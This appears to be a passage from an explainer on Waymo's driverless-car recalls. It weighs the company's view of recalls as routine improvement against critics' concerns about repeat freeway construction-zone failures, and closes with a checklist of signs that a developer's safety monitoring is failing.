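Waymo presents its recalls as part of normal improvement. In June, it described the construction-zone fault to Quartz (2026) as "an area of improvement" and said it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily. In November, a spokesperson called the two new recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". There is a good case for this view, because a recall is often a formal record of a fault the company has already repaired. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), for example, dates from May 2025 but covers software that predates a November 2024 release. If the public treated every recall as a scandal, companies would have a reason to file fewer. A software update can also reach a whole fleet in two weeks, while owners of ordinary cars may never bring them in for repair.

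Critics see the same list of recalls as evidence that the company patches its software only after something goes wrong on a public road. AutoConnectedCar describes Waymo as discovering its blind spots this way, which puts people nearby at risk. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car drove through a closed freeway in May, posted that it had sped up among construction trucks while police chased it. "Just saw death flash before my eyes," he wrote, in a post quoted by SFist (2026). The construction workers were also at risk, though they had not chosen to ride in the car.

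Both views are partly right, and counting recalls isn't enough to choose between them. No developer can list every danger in advance, so some failures will appear first in public, and a company that finds and reports one is using monitoring as intended. That defence is much weaker when the failure has happened before. After April, Waymo knew that its cars could drive into freeway roadworks, and engineers can stage roadworks on a track. By November, the company was still learning from live construction sites what it should mostly have been able to learn elsewhere.

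### Signs that monitoring is failing

A regulator, or a cautious developer, should look for these signs:

- A known kind of failure returns after a repair, possibly under a new name.
- Police, passengers or schools keep finding serious failures before the company does.
- The company can say how many times its cars failed in a situation, but not how many times they met it.
- Several cars make the same mistake on the same day because nobody stopped the others after the first.
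- When asked about a particular hazard, the company answers with its overall crash rate.
- Engineers close an investigation after finding one cause, without checking whether the dangerous behaviour has stopped.
- A temporary restriction has no deadline for a permanent repair and no agreed test for lifting it.
- Reports of a problem fall just after somebody changes its definition or the trigger that records it.
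- Nobody can say which earlier test results the latest update has put in doubt.
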